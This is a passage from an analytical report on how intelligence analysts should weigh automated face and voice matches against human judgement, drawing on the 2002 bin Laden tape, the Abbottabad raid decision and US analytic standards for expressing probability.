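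If his account is right, the app gave a false name but the agents did not act on it. They may have doubted the result, or been influenced by the crowd filming them. A second scan with the same app is a poor check on the first. The department has not published the app's error rate, although agents had used it more than 100,000 times by early 2026. The immigration service plans to give the app or something similar to more than a thousand local police forces.

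Cases like these cannot show whether reviewers more often accept a wrong match or dismiss a correct one. A wrongly arrested man can go to court and to the press. When a reviewer dismisses a correct match, the wanted person has no reason to complain, and the agency may never find out.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

The simplest remedy is to have the examiner judge the face or voice before seeing the software's answer. This gives the agency an answer the software did not influence, which it can average with the software's score by a fixed rule, or use to spot a disagreement and look into it. It can do neither if the examiner saw the score first. Judging first does not stop people from changing their minds for bad reasons, however. Participants in the time-pressure experiment all judged first and still gave up right answers when the system was wrong.

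Suppose an analyst writes "probably different", changes this to "probably same" after seeing the machine's score, and then to "definitely same" after reading an informant's report. Only the first entry is based on the face alone, so it is the one to report as the analyst's independent opinion.

### Hiding and shuffling scores

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the most cautious approach is to hide scores and biographical details from the reviewer and show the candidates in random order. The evidence for random order comes from a 2012 fingerprint experiment they describe, in which Itiel Dror and colleagues rearranged the lists that a fingerprint database had produced. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

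An agency can hide the score while the examiner compares the faces and reveal it later, preferably as a likelihood ratio. During the comparison, a score can only bias the examiner. Once the examiner has recorded an answer, a score is more useful than a bare "match" because it shows how close the decision was. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw scores were less biased than those who saw only a verdict, but this doesn't rule out hiding the score at first, because their finding and the one that supports hiding scores concern different stages.

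Shuffling the faces works better for short lists than long ones. The software's ranking is evidence of which face is the right one, so a reviewer who works through 50 faces in random order will take longer and may tire before reaching it. Whoever combines the results should still use the original ranking or scores, which may be the agency's most accurate evidence.

### Blind second reviews

A second review is blind only if the second examiner cannot work out what the first one decided. Leaving the verdict off the form may not be enough, because an examiner who receives only cases already called a match can infer the verdict from being sent the case. The agency should mix in cases that the first examiner rejected or could not decide.

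Faces known to be wrong can also be added to the candidate list. Stewart and Kukucka give the example of people who resemble the suspect but died before the crime. Choosing one of these faces is plainly a mistake, whereas with an ordinary list nobody can tell at the time whether the reviewer has picked an innocent person. Over many lists, these mistakes give an estimate of how often that reviewer is wrong.

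### Revealing the file in stages

Dror and Kukucka have proposed a general procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded. Under it, examiners never see information that is irrelevant to the comparison. They see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible, and record their opinion before and after seeing it. For a face search, the examiner could first describe the unknown face, then view the candidates one at a time after a reminder that the right person may not be among them. The examiner would then see the machine's score, followed by any facts needed to interpret the pictures, such as the suspect's age in the older one.

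Stewart and Kukucka recommend this approach but did not test it. It is reasonable to infer that it would help with face searches, given what goes wrong without it. They acknowledge that late disclosure may not prevent bias, although it makes any sudden change of mind visible. It also takes time and at least one other person to control the file, which a small team may not have.

Withholding the case file from the examiner is safe only if somebody else reads it. The most useful evidence in Dillon's case was his distance from the restaurant and the licence plate records. The officer who asked for the warrant needed that evidence, even though an examiner comparing the pictures did not. An agency that adopts staged disclosure should name someone to look for evidence beyond the face comparison, and that person should be free to reject a match that both the software and the examiner support.

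## When a senior analyst disagrees with the machine

On November 12, 2002, the Qatari broadcaster al-Jazeera played a recording attributed to Osama bin Laden. US intelligence agencies judged that the voice was his, but a Swiss institute's software pointed to an impostor. Early news reports said the institute was 95 per cent certain, far more than its test could support. The dispute raised most of the questions an agency faces when a senior analyst rejects a machine's answer.

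### The experts who heard bin Laden

On the four-and-a-half-minute tape, the speaker praised recent attacks in Bali, Moscow and elsewhere and threatened more. Many US officials, including the FBI's top counter-terrorism official, had said publicly that bin Laden was probably dead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bin Laden ‘Could Be’ on Tape*. Within six days of the broadcast, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had concluded from a technical and linguistic analysis that the tape was authentic, unedited and only weeks old. A White House spokesman conceded that this was not 100 per cent certain, as the Associated Press' *U.S. intelligence authenticates bin Laden tape* (2002) reports.

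The agencies did not publish their method. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the sound was too poor for even the most sophisticated voice-print technology to give a clear answer. The Intercept (2018), using documents that Edward Snowden leaked, dates the NSA's automated speaker recognition to at least 2003. The American verdict therefore probably depended mainly on people who listened to the voice and studied the language, perhaps with help from software.

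Tom Owen, a forensic voice analyst whom American television networks consulted, compared the tape with a 1998 interview. He switched between 2.5-second segments of each and concluded "Same guy", according to Popular Science's *Graphing the Voice of Terror*. But the recordings had only about six words in common, and the board that certified him requires at least 20 for a positive identification. Owen also said that the noise would defeat any computer, but the same noise also hid much of what he looked for in pictures of the sound.

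The journalist Peter Bergen, who had met bin Laden and heard his voice many times, was 98 per cent sure the tape was genuine. He relied partly on the rhetoric, such as the word "pharaoh", which bin Laden's circle had used for the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. Such wording helps to rule out an outsider's hoax but does little to rule out an imitator working for al-Qaeda, whose writers would have chosen the same words. The references to recent attacks help to date the tape but do not identify the speaker.

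### The software that heard an impostor

The French television channel France 2 commissioned the Dalle Molle Institute for Perceptual Artificial Intelligence (IDIAP) in Switzerland to test the tape. Its researchers built a computer model of bin Laden's voice from earlier recordings and compared the new tape with it. The score fell on the impostor side of the threshold.

Accounts of how certain the institute was differ widely. Swissinfo's *Bin Laden tape “faked”* and RFE/RL (2002) both reported 95 per cent certainty. In The Irish Times' *Experts cast doubt over 'bin Laden tape'*, the researcher Samy Bengio said only that the speaker "could be an impostor". *Swiss tests cast doubt on whether terror tape was from Bin Laden* (Bulman, 2002) reported that the institute's director, Hervé Bourlard, soon described the test as inconclusive for lack of data. If forced to choose, he would say the speaker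 was not bin Laden, but he did not consider a system that made one mistake in 20 tests very reliable. Popular Science later put the probability of an impostor at 55 to 60 per cent.

### What was wrong with "95 per cent certain"

The Irish Times' *Bin Laden tape fake* explains where the 95 per cent came from. The researchers had tested the software on 20 known recordings of bin Laden, and it recognised him in 19. The report concluded that there was only a 5 per cent risk of error in calling the new tape a fake.

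That conclusion does not follow. Accepting 19 of 20 genuine tapes suggests that the software rejects about 5 per cent of genuine tapes, but it does not measure how often the software rejects an impostor. A useless system that rejected 5 per cent of all recordings at random would also accept, on average, 19 of 20 genuine tapes.

The weight of a rejection depends on both rates:

likelihood ratio = share of genuine tapes rejected / share of impostor tapes rejected

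Suppose other intelligence had made it 95 per cent likely that the speaker was bin Laden (prior odds of 19 to 1), and that the software rejects 5 per cent of genuine tapes. The table shows how the answer changes with the share of impostors the software rejects.

| Impostors rejected | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds for bin Laden | Probability that it is bin Laden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1/19 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
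| 50% | 1/10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 5% | 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

If the software caught 95 per cent of impostors, its rejection would leave open whether the speaker was bin Laden. If it caught only half of skilled imitators, the speaker would still probably be bin Laden. Somebody who started from even odds and knew that the software caught 95 per cent of impostors would be right to be 95 per cent certain that the speaker was an impostor.

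The prior of 19 to 1 is an illustration. An analyst could not take it from the CIA's and NSA's verdict, because the agencies reached it partly by listening to the same tape. The prior has to come from other evidence, such as whether bin Laden was alive and whether al-Qaeda had ever released a fake.

One rejection in 20 also gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. If the prior odds are 19 to 1 and the system rejects 95 per cent of impostors, the probability that the speaker was bin Laden could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 83 per cent.

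Popular Science gives a fuller account of the test, with different counts. The researchers built the model from 15 recordings of bin Laden, then tested it on 15 others and on 16 recordings of other Arabic speakers. The software rejected all 16 recordings of other speakers and wrongly rejected one of bin Laden. The institute did therefore test the software on other speakers, but the figure of 95 per cent did not use those results.

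Only two of those 16 recordings were imitations of bin Laden, both by the same person. Software that was fooled by half of this mimic's attempts would still reject both recordings one time in four. *Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?* (Mariéthoz and Bengio, 2005), a later paper from the institute, found that a professional imitator could fool human listeners but not the software. The assumption that half of imitators get through may therefore be too pessimistic for software of that period, although one imitator is too few to establish the rate.

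The exact score supports a much weaker conclusion than the verdict "rejected". The new tape fell just beyond the threshold, which is why the estimated probability of an impostor was 55 to 60 per cent. If that estimate assumed even prior odds, the likelihood ratio was only 1.2 to 1.5 in favour of an impostor. A prior probability of 95 per cent that the speaker was bin Laden would then fall to 93 or 94 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

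The researchers also could not test the software on bin Laden in every condition that might have changed his voice. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Bourlard argued that poor sound did not explain the result because the software had recognised bin Laden on even worse recordings. This is reasonable, but recordings can be poor in different ways. Speech Technology's *Bin Laden Speaking* says that the tape had apparently passed through a telephone and been copied many times. *Introduction to forensic voice comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) explains that analysts can mistake differences in recording conditions for a difference between speakers.

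Researchers in Slovenia found important differences between the November tape and older ones, but could not tell whether bin Laden was ill or somebody was imitating him. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *OSAMA BIN LADEN* suggests that the Americans may have relied too much on listening and the Swiss too much on machine analysis. IDIAP declined to analyse the next tape, in February 2003. Hughes's *Swiss won’t verify “bin Laden” tape* reports that IDIAP thought it unlikely that anybody could ever authenticate the November tape, because the sound was poor and there were too few voice samples.

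### What bin Laden's survival shows

US forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, so he was alive when al-Jazeera broadcast the tape. This rules out theories that depended on his being dead. In 2004, for example, MIT Technology Review's *The Voice of Osama bin Laden* argued that he had probably died around the time of the battle of Tora Bora in late 2001, and that one of his sons was imitating him on later tapes.

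His survival makes it more likely that he made the 2002 recording but does not prove it, because a leader who is sick or in hiding might also use an imitator. Suppose the evidence in 2002 left a 50 per cent chance that the tape was genuine, a 40 per cent chance that he was dead and it was a fake, and a 10 per cent chance that he was alive and it was a fake. Learning that he was alive rules out the second possibility, so the chance that the tape was genuine rises to 50/60, or 83 per cent.

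Later voice matches provide less support than they seem to. *Public Enemy No. 1 Speaks!* (Cusmariu, 2006), an internal NSA memo, reports that software matched a new bin Laden tape to an earlier message with "99% confidence". But the software compared the tape with messages the agency had already accepted as genuine. If one impostor had recorded them all, including the new tape, the software would still have found a match. A comparison with a filmed interview from before 2001 would avoid this problem.

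The tape was probably genuine, given that bin Laden was alive, people who knew his voice recognised it, and the software's score was close to the threshold. Even if the American experts were right, one success does not show how often their method works.

### The case for following a tested rule

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians did. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the same case in a 1989 review. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) cite that review in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as evidence that simple models often beat intuition in areas from graduate admissions to parole. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared the two approaches across 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better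 in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6 to 16 per cent.

A formula has the advantage of giving the same answer whenever it receives the same evidence. An expert may weigh a detail heavily one day and ignore it on another, or be swayed by a vivid recent case.

NSA software seems to have been right in one case when most people were wrong. In another memo, *Technology that Identifies People by the Sound of Their Voices*, Cusmariu (2006) says that analysis of a recording after the invasion of Iraq identified the speaker as Saddam Hussein, "contrary to prevalent beliefs". An agency that let majority opinion overrule the software would have dismissed the match. However, Cusmariu worked on the technology and gives no error rates, so the memo may report successes selectively.

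In attribution, following the rule means combining a prior with a likelihood ratio from a system tested on similar recordings, not just accepting a raw similarity score. If the agency has never tested the system on such material, it has no tested rule to follow.

Forecasters have faced the same problem. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes tournaments that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015 on questions such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. One research team had no statistical models for most of the questions, so it collected forecasts from volunteers and looked for ways to improve them. An agency with only one recording in a rare dialect may also have to rely on expert judgement.

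### The broken leg exception

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but this one is easy to verify and has an obvious effect.

In attribution, a "broken leg" can change either the prior probability or the likelihood ratio. If the target was in prison at the time of the video, the prior probability that he appears in it is close to zero, and even a strong face match should not change the conclusion. If he had throat surgery a week before a call, a low voice-match score may no longer be evidence that someone else made it, because he might score low even if he is the caller. The surgery moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, but it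 is not evidence that he made the call.

An objection such as "It just doesn't sound like him" is different because nobody can check it separately from the voice. It may still be good evidence if the analyst knows the target well, but the agency should weigh it by that analyst's track record.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. The time-pressure experiment on face matching fits that warning, since nearly three-quarters of the final errors came from people contradicting the machine when it was right. The invented figures below show why the number of exceptions matters. The software makes 1,000 yes-or-no comparisons and gets 50 wrong.

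| Times the analyst overrules it | Machine errors corrected | Correct answers reversed | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 90 |

The analyst who overruled the software 100 times caught 30 of its mistakes, twice as many as the one who overruled it 20 times, but introduced 70 new ones and nearly doubled the total number of errors. If false matches and misses do equal harm, overruling the software helps only when more than half of the changes are right. An agency should therefore count every change, right or wrong. Colleagues may remember the successes, especially a dramatic one, and never hear about the failures.

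### Whether senior analysts are more accurate

The best evidence from intelligence work concerns forecasts of events, not faces or voices. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Senior analysts distinguished events that happened from events that did not with an AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.909 for junior analysts.

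The difference was statistically significant but small, and experience may not have caused it. For example, the unit might have promoted people who were already good forecasters. Seniority made no difference to calibration. Analysts at both levels tended to be underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50 per cent.

Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts found no benefit from experience. Even his best forecasters' predictions accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the intelligence unit's. Part of that gap may be because Tetlock asked about events up to five years away, while the unit's forecasts mostly covered a year or less.

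Mellers and colleagues studied what predicts accuracy, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They spent longer on questions and revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy. Accuracy was fairly consistent over time, so past scores helped predict later ones.

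These results suggest that a senior analyst's view of a region or an armed group may deserve slightly more weight than a junior's, mainly in setting the prior. They are no reason to trust a senior analyst more when comparing faces or voices. In the research on passport officers described earlier, years of experience were unrelated to accuracy at matching faces.

### Finding out why they disagree

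Suppose other intelligence gives a 20 per cent probability that a caller is a certain commander. The software's likelihood ratio is 200 in favour, which raises the probability to 98 per cent. A senior analyst who has followed the commander for years listens to the call and says the caller is somebody else.

The agency should first ask what the analyst knows that the system does not. She may know something about the commander, such as a report that he was in hospital that day, or about the recording, such as that his brother often used the phone. Or she may have only an impression of the voice. The agency can check the hospital report or the phone's history, and it should include the brother in the calculation as a possible speaker.

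The agency should then check whether her fact is already reflected in the prior. If the hospital report lowered the prior from 60 to 20 per cent, it already divided the odds by six. Using it again as an objection to the match would divide them by six a second time, from 50 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

It also matters whether she formed her judgement before seeing the score. If she formed it afterwards, general distrust of software might explain her answer. She could still be right, because a surprising score may lead an analyst to notice something she had missed. But the agency should then get a second opinion from a qualified listener who has not heard about the disagreement.

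One NSA case shows why records need to show whether the software or the expert judged first. In his memo on identifying voices, Cusmariu describes an urgent comparison of the voices of a terrorist called Abu Hakim and a man the FBI had interrogated in Iraq. The software found no match, and a native-speaking linguist "fully confirmed" the result. Cusmariu doesn't say whether the linguist already knew the software's answer. If so, the confirmation was weaker than it appears.

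Her record on similar recordings determines how much her impression should count. The veteran in the earlier example missed the target in 10 of 100 clips and wrongly heard him in 3 of 100 clips of other men with the same accent. If she does as well, her "not him" has a likelihood ratio of 10/97, or about 1/10. Her record on public speeches would be less relevant, since a man may sound very different on a private call.

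The software's record on similar recordings may matter even more. Suppose its ratio of 200 came from tests on clear calls, and new tests on noisy calls like this one give a ratio of only 10. The table shows the possible results, assuming that her errors are independent of the software's and that the only other possible speakers are men with the same accent.

| Software's likelihood ratio | Software alone | Software and analyst together |
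|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 71% | 20% |

If the ratio is 200, the caller is probably the commander despite the analyst's objection, but if it is 10, he probably isn't. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends largely on a test, and neither confidence nor seniority can substitute for it. If the agency can't run that test, it should not use the ratio of 200 and should look for evidence from outside the recording.

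The same questions help with the 2002 tape. The Swiss result did not influence the CIA and NSA, which had already reached their verdict. Some of the experts knew bin Laden's voice and dialect well, but nobody published how accurately they had told genuine recordings of him from imitations. The Swiss institute published test results, but they covered too few imitations. Outsiders therefore could not tell from either side's confidence which to believe.

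### How rank affects dissent

A senior analyst's opinion can probably sway colleagues as much as a machine's score, since the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment followed a person's label as readily as a computer's. If a chief says the voice is the target's and four junior analysts then agree, the five opinions on file may amount to only one independent judgement.

Pressure to agree can also affect whole organisations. All the French laboratories that France 2 approached about the bin Laden tape refused to take part. According to Dawn, they suggested it was not in their interest to second-guess the American finding. A decision maker who heard no objections from France might have concluded, wrongly, that French specialists agreed with the CIA.

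The forecasting teams that Mellers and colleagues studied were more accurate than people working alone, partly because members shared information and criticised their own reasoning. For attribution, each analyst can write down a probability before any discussion. The most junior should then speak first and the most senior last, so that nobody has to openly contradict the chief to disagree.

Rank can also protect analytical techniques from scrutiny. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the "common sense" of prestigious insiders has taken the place of systematic testing for many of these techniques. A rule that lets senior analysts always overrule the software needs testing like any other method, and so does a rule that lets nobody overrule it.

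### Recording a dissent

In October 2002, a month before the bin Laden tape, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau formally dissented. It did not find the evidence compelling, and it doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

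The classified estimate set out the bureau's reasons alongside the majority view, so officials who read it could see which evidence was in dispute. The public version released that month omitted the bureau's dissent, so readers could not tell how strongly one agency objected. The bureau was right about the question it disputed, but that did not make it reliable on every other question. It did not dissent from the estimate's main finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

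When a face or voice identification is disputed, the record should include each side's probability and reasons, whether the analyst had seen the machine's score, and what evidence would change either assessment. A note such as "the senior analyst has reservations" is of little use later, because nobody can check whether the analyst was right.

An agency can score these probabilities once it learns the answer. Mandel and Barnes use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

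Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the software gave a 90 per cent probability of a match and the senior analyst gave 30 per cent. If the man was the target, the software scores 0.01 and the analyst 0.49. If he was not, the software scores 0.81 and the analyst 0.09. A better score in a single case may be luck, but the average over many disagreements shows whose probabilities have been more accurate.

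The real cases an agency resolves may not be typical, so it can also mix recordings of known people into the analysts' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. This would show how often senior analysts are right on material like their real cases, including when they disagree with the software.

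## Deciding and reporting when time is short

An analyst with an hour left has to estimate from the evidence how likely it is that the man in a recording is the target. Somebody else, usually a commander or minister, decides how likely it must be before a unit acts. That threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake, so 90 per cent may be more than enough for following a car and far too little for bombing it. If the analyst lowers the estimate because a mistake would be terrible, the analyst and the commander may both end up allowing for the same danger.

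### How likely is likely enough

The rule follows from the expected harms used earlier for inconclusive results, where p is the probability that the man is the target, F the harm of acting against the wrong man and M the harm of letting the target go. If waiting is not an option, acting does less expected harm when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The ratios below are invented.

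| Action | Harm of a wrong action compared with a missed chance | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 50 times as bad | 98% |
| Raid to detain him | Twice as bad | 67% |
| Following his car with a drone | One-tenth as bad | 9% |

Equivalently, the odds must exceed F/M. If the prior probability is 1 in 100, an air strike needs a likelihood ratio of about 5,000, while surveillance needs only about 10. A weak voice match can therefore justify surveillance.

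A high threshold also requires accurate calibration. The odds are 19 to 1 at 95 per cent and 49 to 1 at 98 per cent, so overstating the likelihood ratio by a factor of 2.6 is enough to push a match with a true probability of 95 per cent over a 98 per cent threshold.

A strike may kill bystanders whether or not the target is the right man, but the formula assumes that acting against the right man does no harm. If C is the harm to bystanders, the threshold rises to (F + C) / (F + M). If C is as large as M, no identification is certain enough to justify the strike.

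### What another hour is worth

Waiting is useful only if the new evidence could change the decision. Suppose a wrong strike causes 100 units of harm and a missed target causes 20. Striking then has the lower expected harm only if the probability that the man is the target is above 83 per cent, and the evidence so far puts it at 90 per cent. In 100 such cases, striking at once would mean 10 wrong strikes, an average harm of 10 units per case.

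A second voice sample would take an hour to get. Suppose tests show that the comparison is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the two voices belong to the same person, and that its errors are independent of the earlier evidence. It would match 81 of the 90 targets and one of the 10 others. If the unit struck only after a match, it would make one wrong strike and miss nine targets, an average harm of 2.8. The second sample would therefore reduce the average harm by 7.2, as long as the man stays where he is.

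If he leaves during the hour, the unit misses him in all 90 cases in which he is the target, an average harm of 18. The expected harm of waiting is:

(1 − chance he leaves) × 2.8 + chance he leaves × 18

This is less than 10 if the chance that he leaves is below about 47 per cent. The unit should wait if that chance is 20 per cent and strike if it is 60 per cent.

A poor source may not help a decision even when waiting for it does no harm. Suppose the only person available is a listener who says "same" for 60 per cent of same-speaker pairs and 40 per cent of different-speaker pairs. The probability would be 93 per cent if the listener said "same" and 86 per cent if the listener said "different". Both are above the threshold for striking, so the unit would strike whatever the listener said.

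### The decision on Abbottabad

In 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The evidence was circumstantial and included no face or voice match, but the decision raised the same questions about probability, delay and consequences.

The CIA had followed a courier, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, to the house. Officials briefed Obama on September 21, 2010, according to Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The house had walls 12 to 18 feet high and no telephone or internet connection, and its residents burned their rubbish. The CIA later learned that a third family lived there and never went out, and that it resembled what analysts expected of bin Laden's family. Cameras also recorded a tall man, whom analysts called "the Pacer",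 walking in the yard. John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, thought he recognised the man's gait, but in CNN's *We Got Him* (2016) he called this instinct.

Time's *How It Went Down* reports that most ways of learning more also raised the risk that bin Laden or Pakistani intelligence would notice. A better drone might crash, for example. The CIA considered testing local sewage for genetic markers, and a doctor vaccinated children in the area in the hope of getting the family's DNA. By about February 2011, the CIA's lead analyst was telling his superiors that the information was unlikely to improve, according to Kompas (2011).

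Advisers looking at this evidence gave Obama very different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) cites an account in which the CIA team leader put it as high as 95 per cent, most people at about 80, Morell at 60, and some at 40 or even 30. Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, said about 40, according to a Washington Post account quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer Obama Took Big Risk* (2011).

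Morell attributed the differences to past experience, since everybody had the same intelligence. He had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The journalist Peter Bergen recounts in PBS's *In Abbottabad bin Laden lived in prison of his own making* that Morell told Obama the circumstantial case for those weapons had been better than the case for bin Laden's presence.

Obama thought the odds that bin Laden was in the house were roughly even. He called it a "55/45 situation" days after the raid (The American Presidency Project, *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"*, 2011) and "probably 50/50" five years later. Some advisers wanted another month or two of intelligence work. Obama told CNN that nobody knew what lay under the house, that the US did not have it constantly in view, and that bin Laden might slip away and not resurface for years. He rejected a missile strike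 because it could kill more bystanders and leave nobody sure whom it had killed.

At the final meeting on April 28, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Vice President Joe Biden opposed the raid. According to Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Gates later changed his mind. Obama gave the order the next morning, and US forces killed bin Laden that weekend.

If waiting was no longer worthwhile, acting at 50 per cent made sense only if a raid on the wrong house would do no more harm than losing bin Laden. That view is defensible for a raid but not for a missile strike, because soldiers on the ground could look at the man before deciding what to do. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the operation, said they would come home if bin Laden was absent. Obama had also made the raid a covert action, so that the government could deny it if the soldiers found nobody and left unnoticed.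 But Obama expected the raid to be hard to keep secret, and one helicopter crashed in the compound.

Face comparison came only after Osama bin Laden had been killed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Background Briefing with Senior Intelligence Official at the Pentagon* (2011), a woman at the house identified him, and CIA specialists who compared photographs of the body with known pictures were 95 per cent certain it was him. The official did not explain what that figure meant. If it was a probability calculated from even prior odds, the likelihood ratio was only 19. DNA analysis then put the chance of a mistaken identity at about one in 11.8 quadrillion.

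### One estimate instead of a spread

Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that his advisers caused this confusion by giving him a range of estimates, because a range always implies a single figure when someone has to choose between actions. They compare the estimates to urns of marbles. If one urn holds 40 per cent red marbles and another 80 per cent, and nobody can tell them apart, the chance of drawing red is 60 per cent. Somebody who believes they are twice as likely to be drawing from the 80 per cent urn should say 67 per cent.

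The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 per cent, well above Obama's 50. Friedman and Zeckhauser infer that he gave the low estimates too much weight, perhaps because people tend to be cautious about uncertain odds or to fall back on 50/50 when a question is complicated. They think caution should affect how the possible outcomes are weighed, rather than the estimate of the odds. If a failed raid had been twice as bad as losing bin Laden, the raid would have been justified only above 67 per cent, so Obama should have gone ahead at 69 but not at 50.

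Their average is only a rough guide. It weights the four figures equally, but most advisers were reportedly near 80 per cent, so an average over people would probably have been higher. They would also discount the lowest estimate because it came from a "red team" told to be sceptical. But Morell describes two CIA reviews, one by the original analysts and one by four outsiders. The agency asked the outsiders what they thought, and they also believed bin Laden was there, though with less confidence; an honest second opinion like this needs no discount for bias.

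Averaging also assumes that everybody has seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with an estimate of 5 per cent. Each then learns a different alarming fact, and one moves to 30 per cent and the other to 40. Together the facts justify an estimate above 40 per cent, so an average would be too low.

They answer several objections. One is that analysts might exaggerate to pull the average their way. They reply that analysts can already do this, and that the team leader's 95 per cent may have been an attempt to sway the president. Another is that the discussion must have been good enough because the raid succeeded. They reply that a poor process can lead to a good outcome. By the same reasoning, one success does not show that the cautious advisers' 40 per cent was a bad estimate.

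They propose that analysts express doubt by reporting how far the estimate could move if the decision maker waited, which they call its responsiveness. They describe three situations in which the estimate starts at 70 per cent. The table shows what waiting a month would be worth in each, assuming that the target stays put, on a scale where losing him does a harm of 20.

| Possible estimates after a month | Value if a wrong raid does a harm of 100 | Value if it does a harm of 20 |
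|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80%, all equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | 0 | 1 |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | 7 | 3 |

"70 per cent, medium confidence" on its own could describe all three rows, but there is a strong reason to wait only in the last. The possible future estimates must average out to the present one, so an analyst who expects the figure to rise should raise it now.

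In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman suggested that the advisers could have given Obama one weighted figure, such as 65 per cent, mentioned that individual estimates ranged from 40 to 95 per cent, and then explained how much the figure might change.

### The US standard for reporting

American intelligence agencies must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive dates from 2007 and its main text from January 2015. The director approved it again in June 2023, according to the intelligence community's web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Technical amendments have added annual training for analysts.

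To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, and the directive strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
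| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that he is probably the caller." Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons contained confidence language that nobody had explained.

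The directive also requires analysts to tell the reader about significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies. They must state the assumptions their judgement depends on, consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their judgement. For a face or voice, the alternatives to name include the brother or a possible voice clone.

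The probability terms are too coarse for some decisions about identity. If a strike requires a probability of 98 per cent, "almost certain" covers figures both above and below that threshold. "Very likely" has the same problem with the 83 per cent threshold in the earlier example. No term covers probabilities below 1 per cent, which are common when a caller could be any of a million men. Giving the number alongside the term solves both problems.

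The Abbottabad case shows how a probability given only in words can be misread. Morell recalls analysts telling Obama in late 2010 that the courier was sheltering bin Laden with "high probability", which a reader using today's table might take to mean 80 to 95 per cent. Time reports that the same team's estimate that December was 60 per cent.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments with national security professionals to test some officials' fear that numbers make a guess look scientific. Professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But those who had to produce numbers themselves became more overconfident, which is a reason to train analysts and score their past estimates.

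Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their data and methods, so an analyst who cites a face match should report how the system performed on similar pictures. The directive has no rules specific to AI or biometrics.

### A procedure for a one-hour deadline

Before the hour starts, the agency needs calibration tables for the kinds of recording it usually receives and test results for its examiners. The commander should also have decided how strong the evidence must be for each possible action. The steps in the table are for a team of at least four people, with several running at once.

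| Minutes | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | A colleague who has not heard or seen the recording writes down the prior and the other people it could be | Bayes' theorem |
| 0–25 | An examiner judges the face or voice without the score or the case file | Experiments on bias |
| 0–20 | A technician checks the source, date, quality and signs of forgery | Tests of software on poor and fake recordings |
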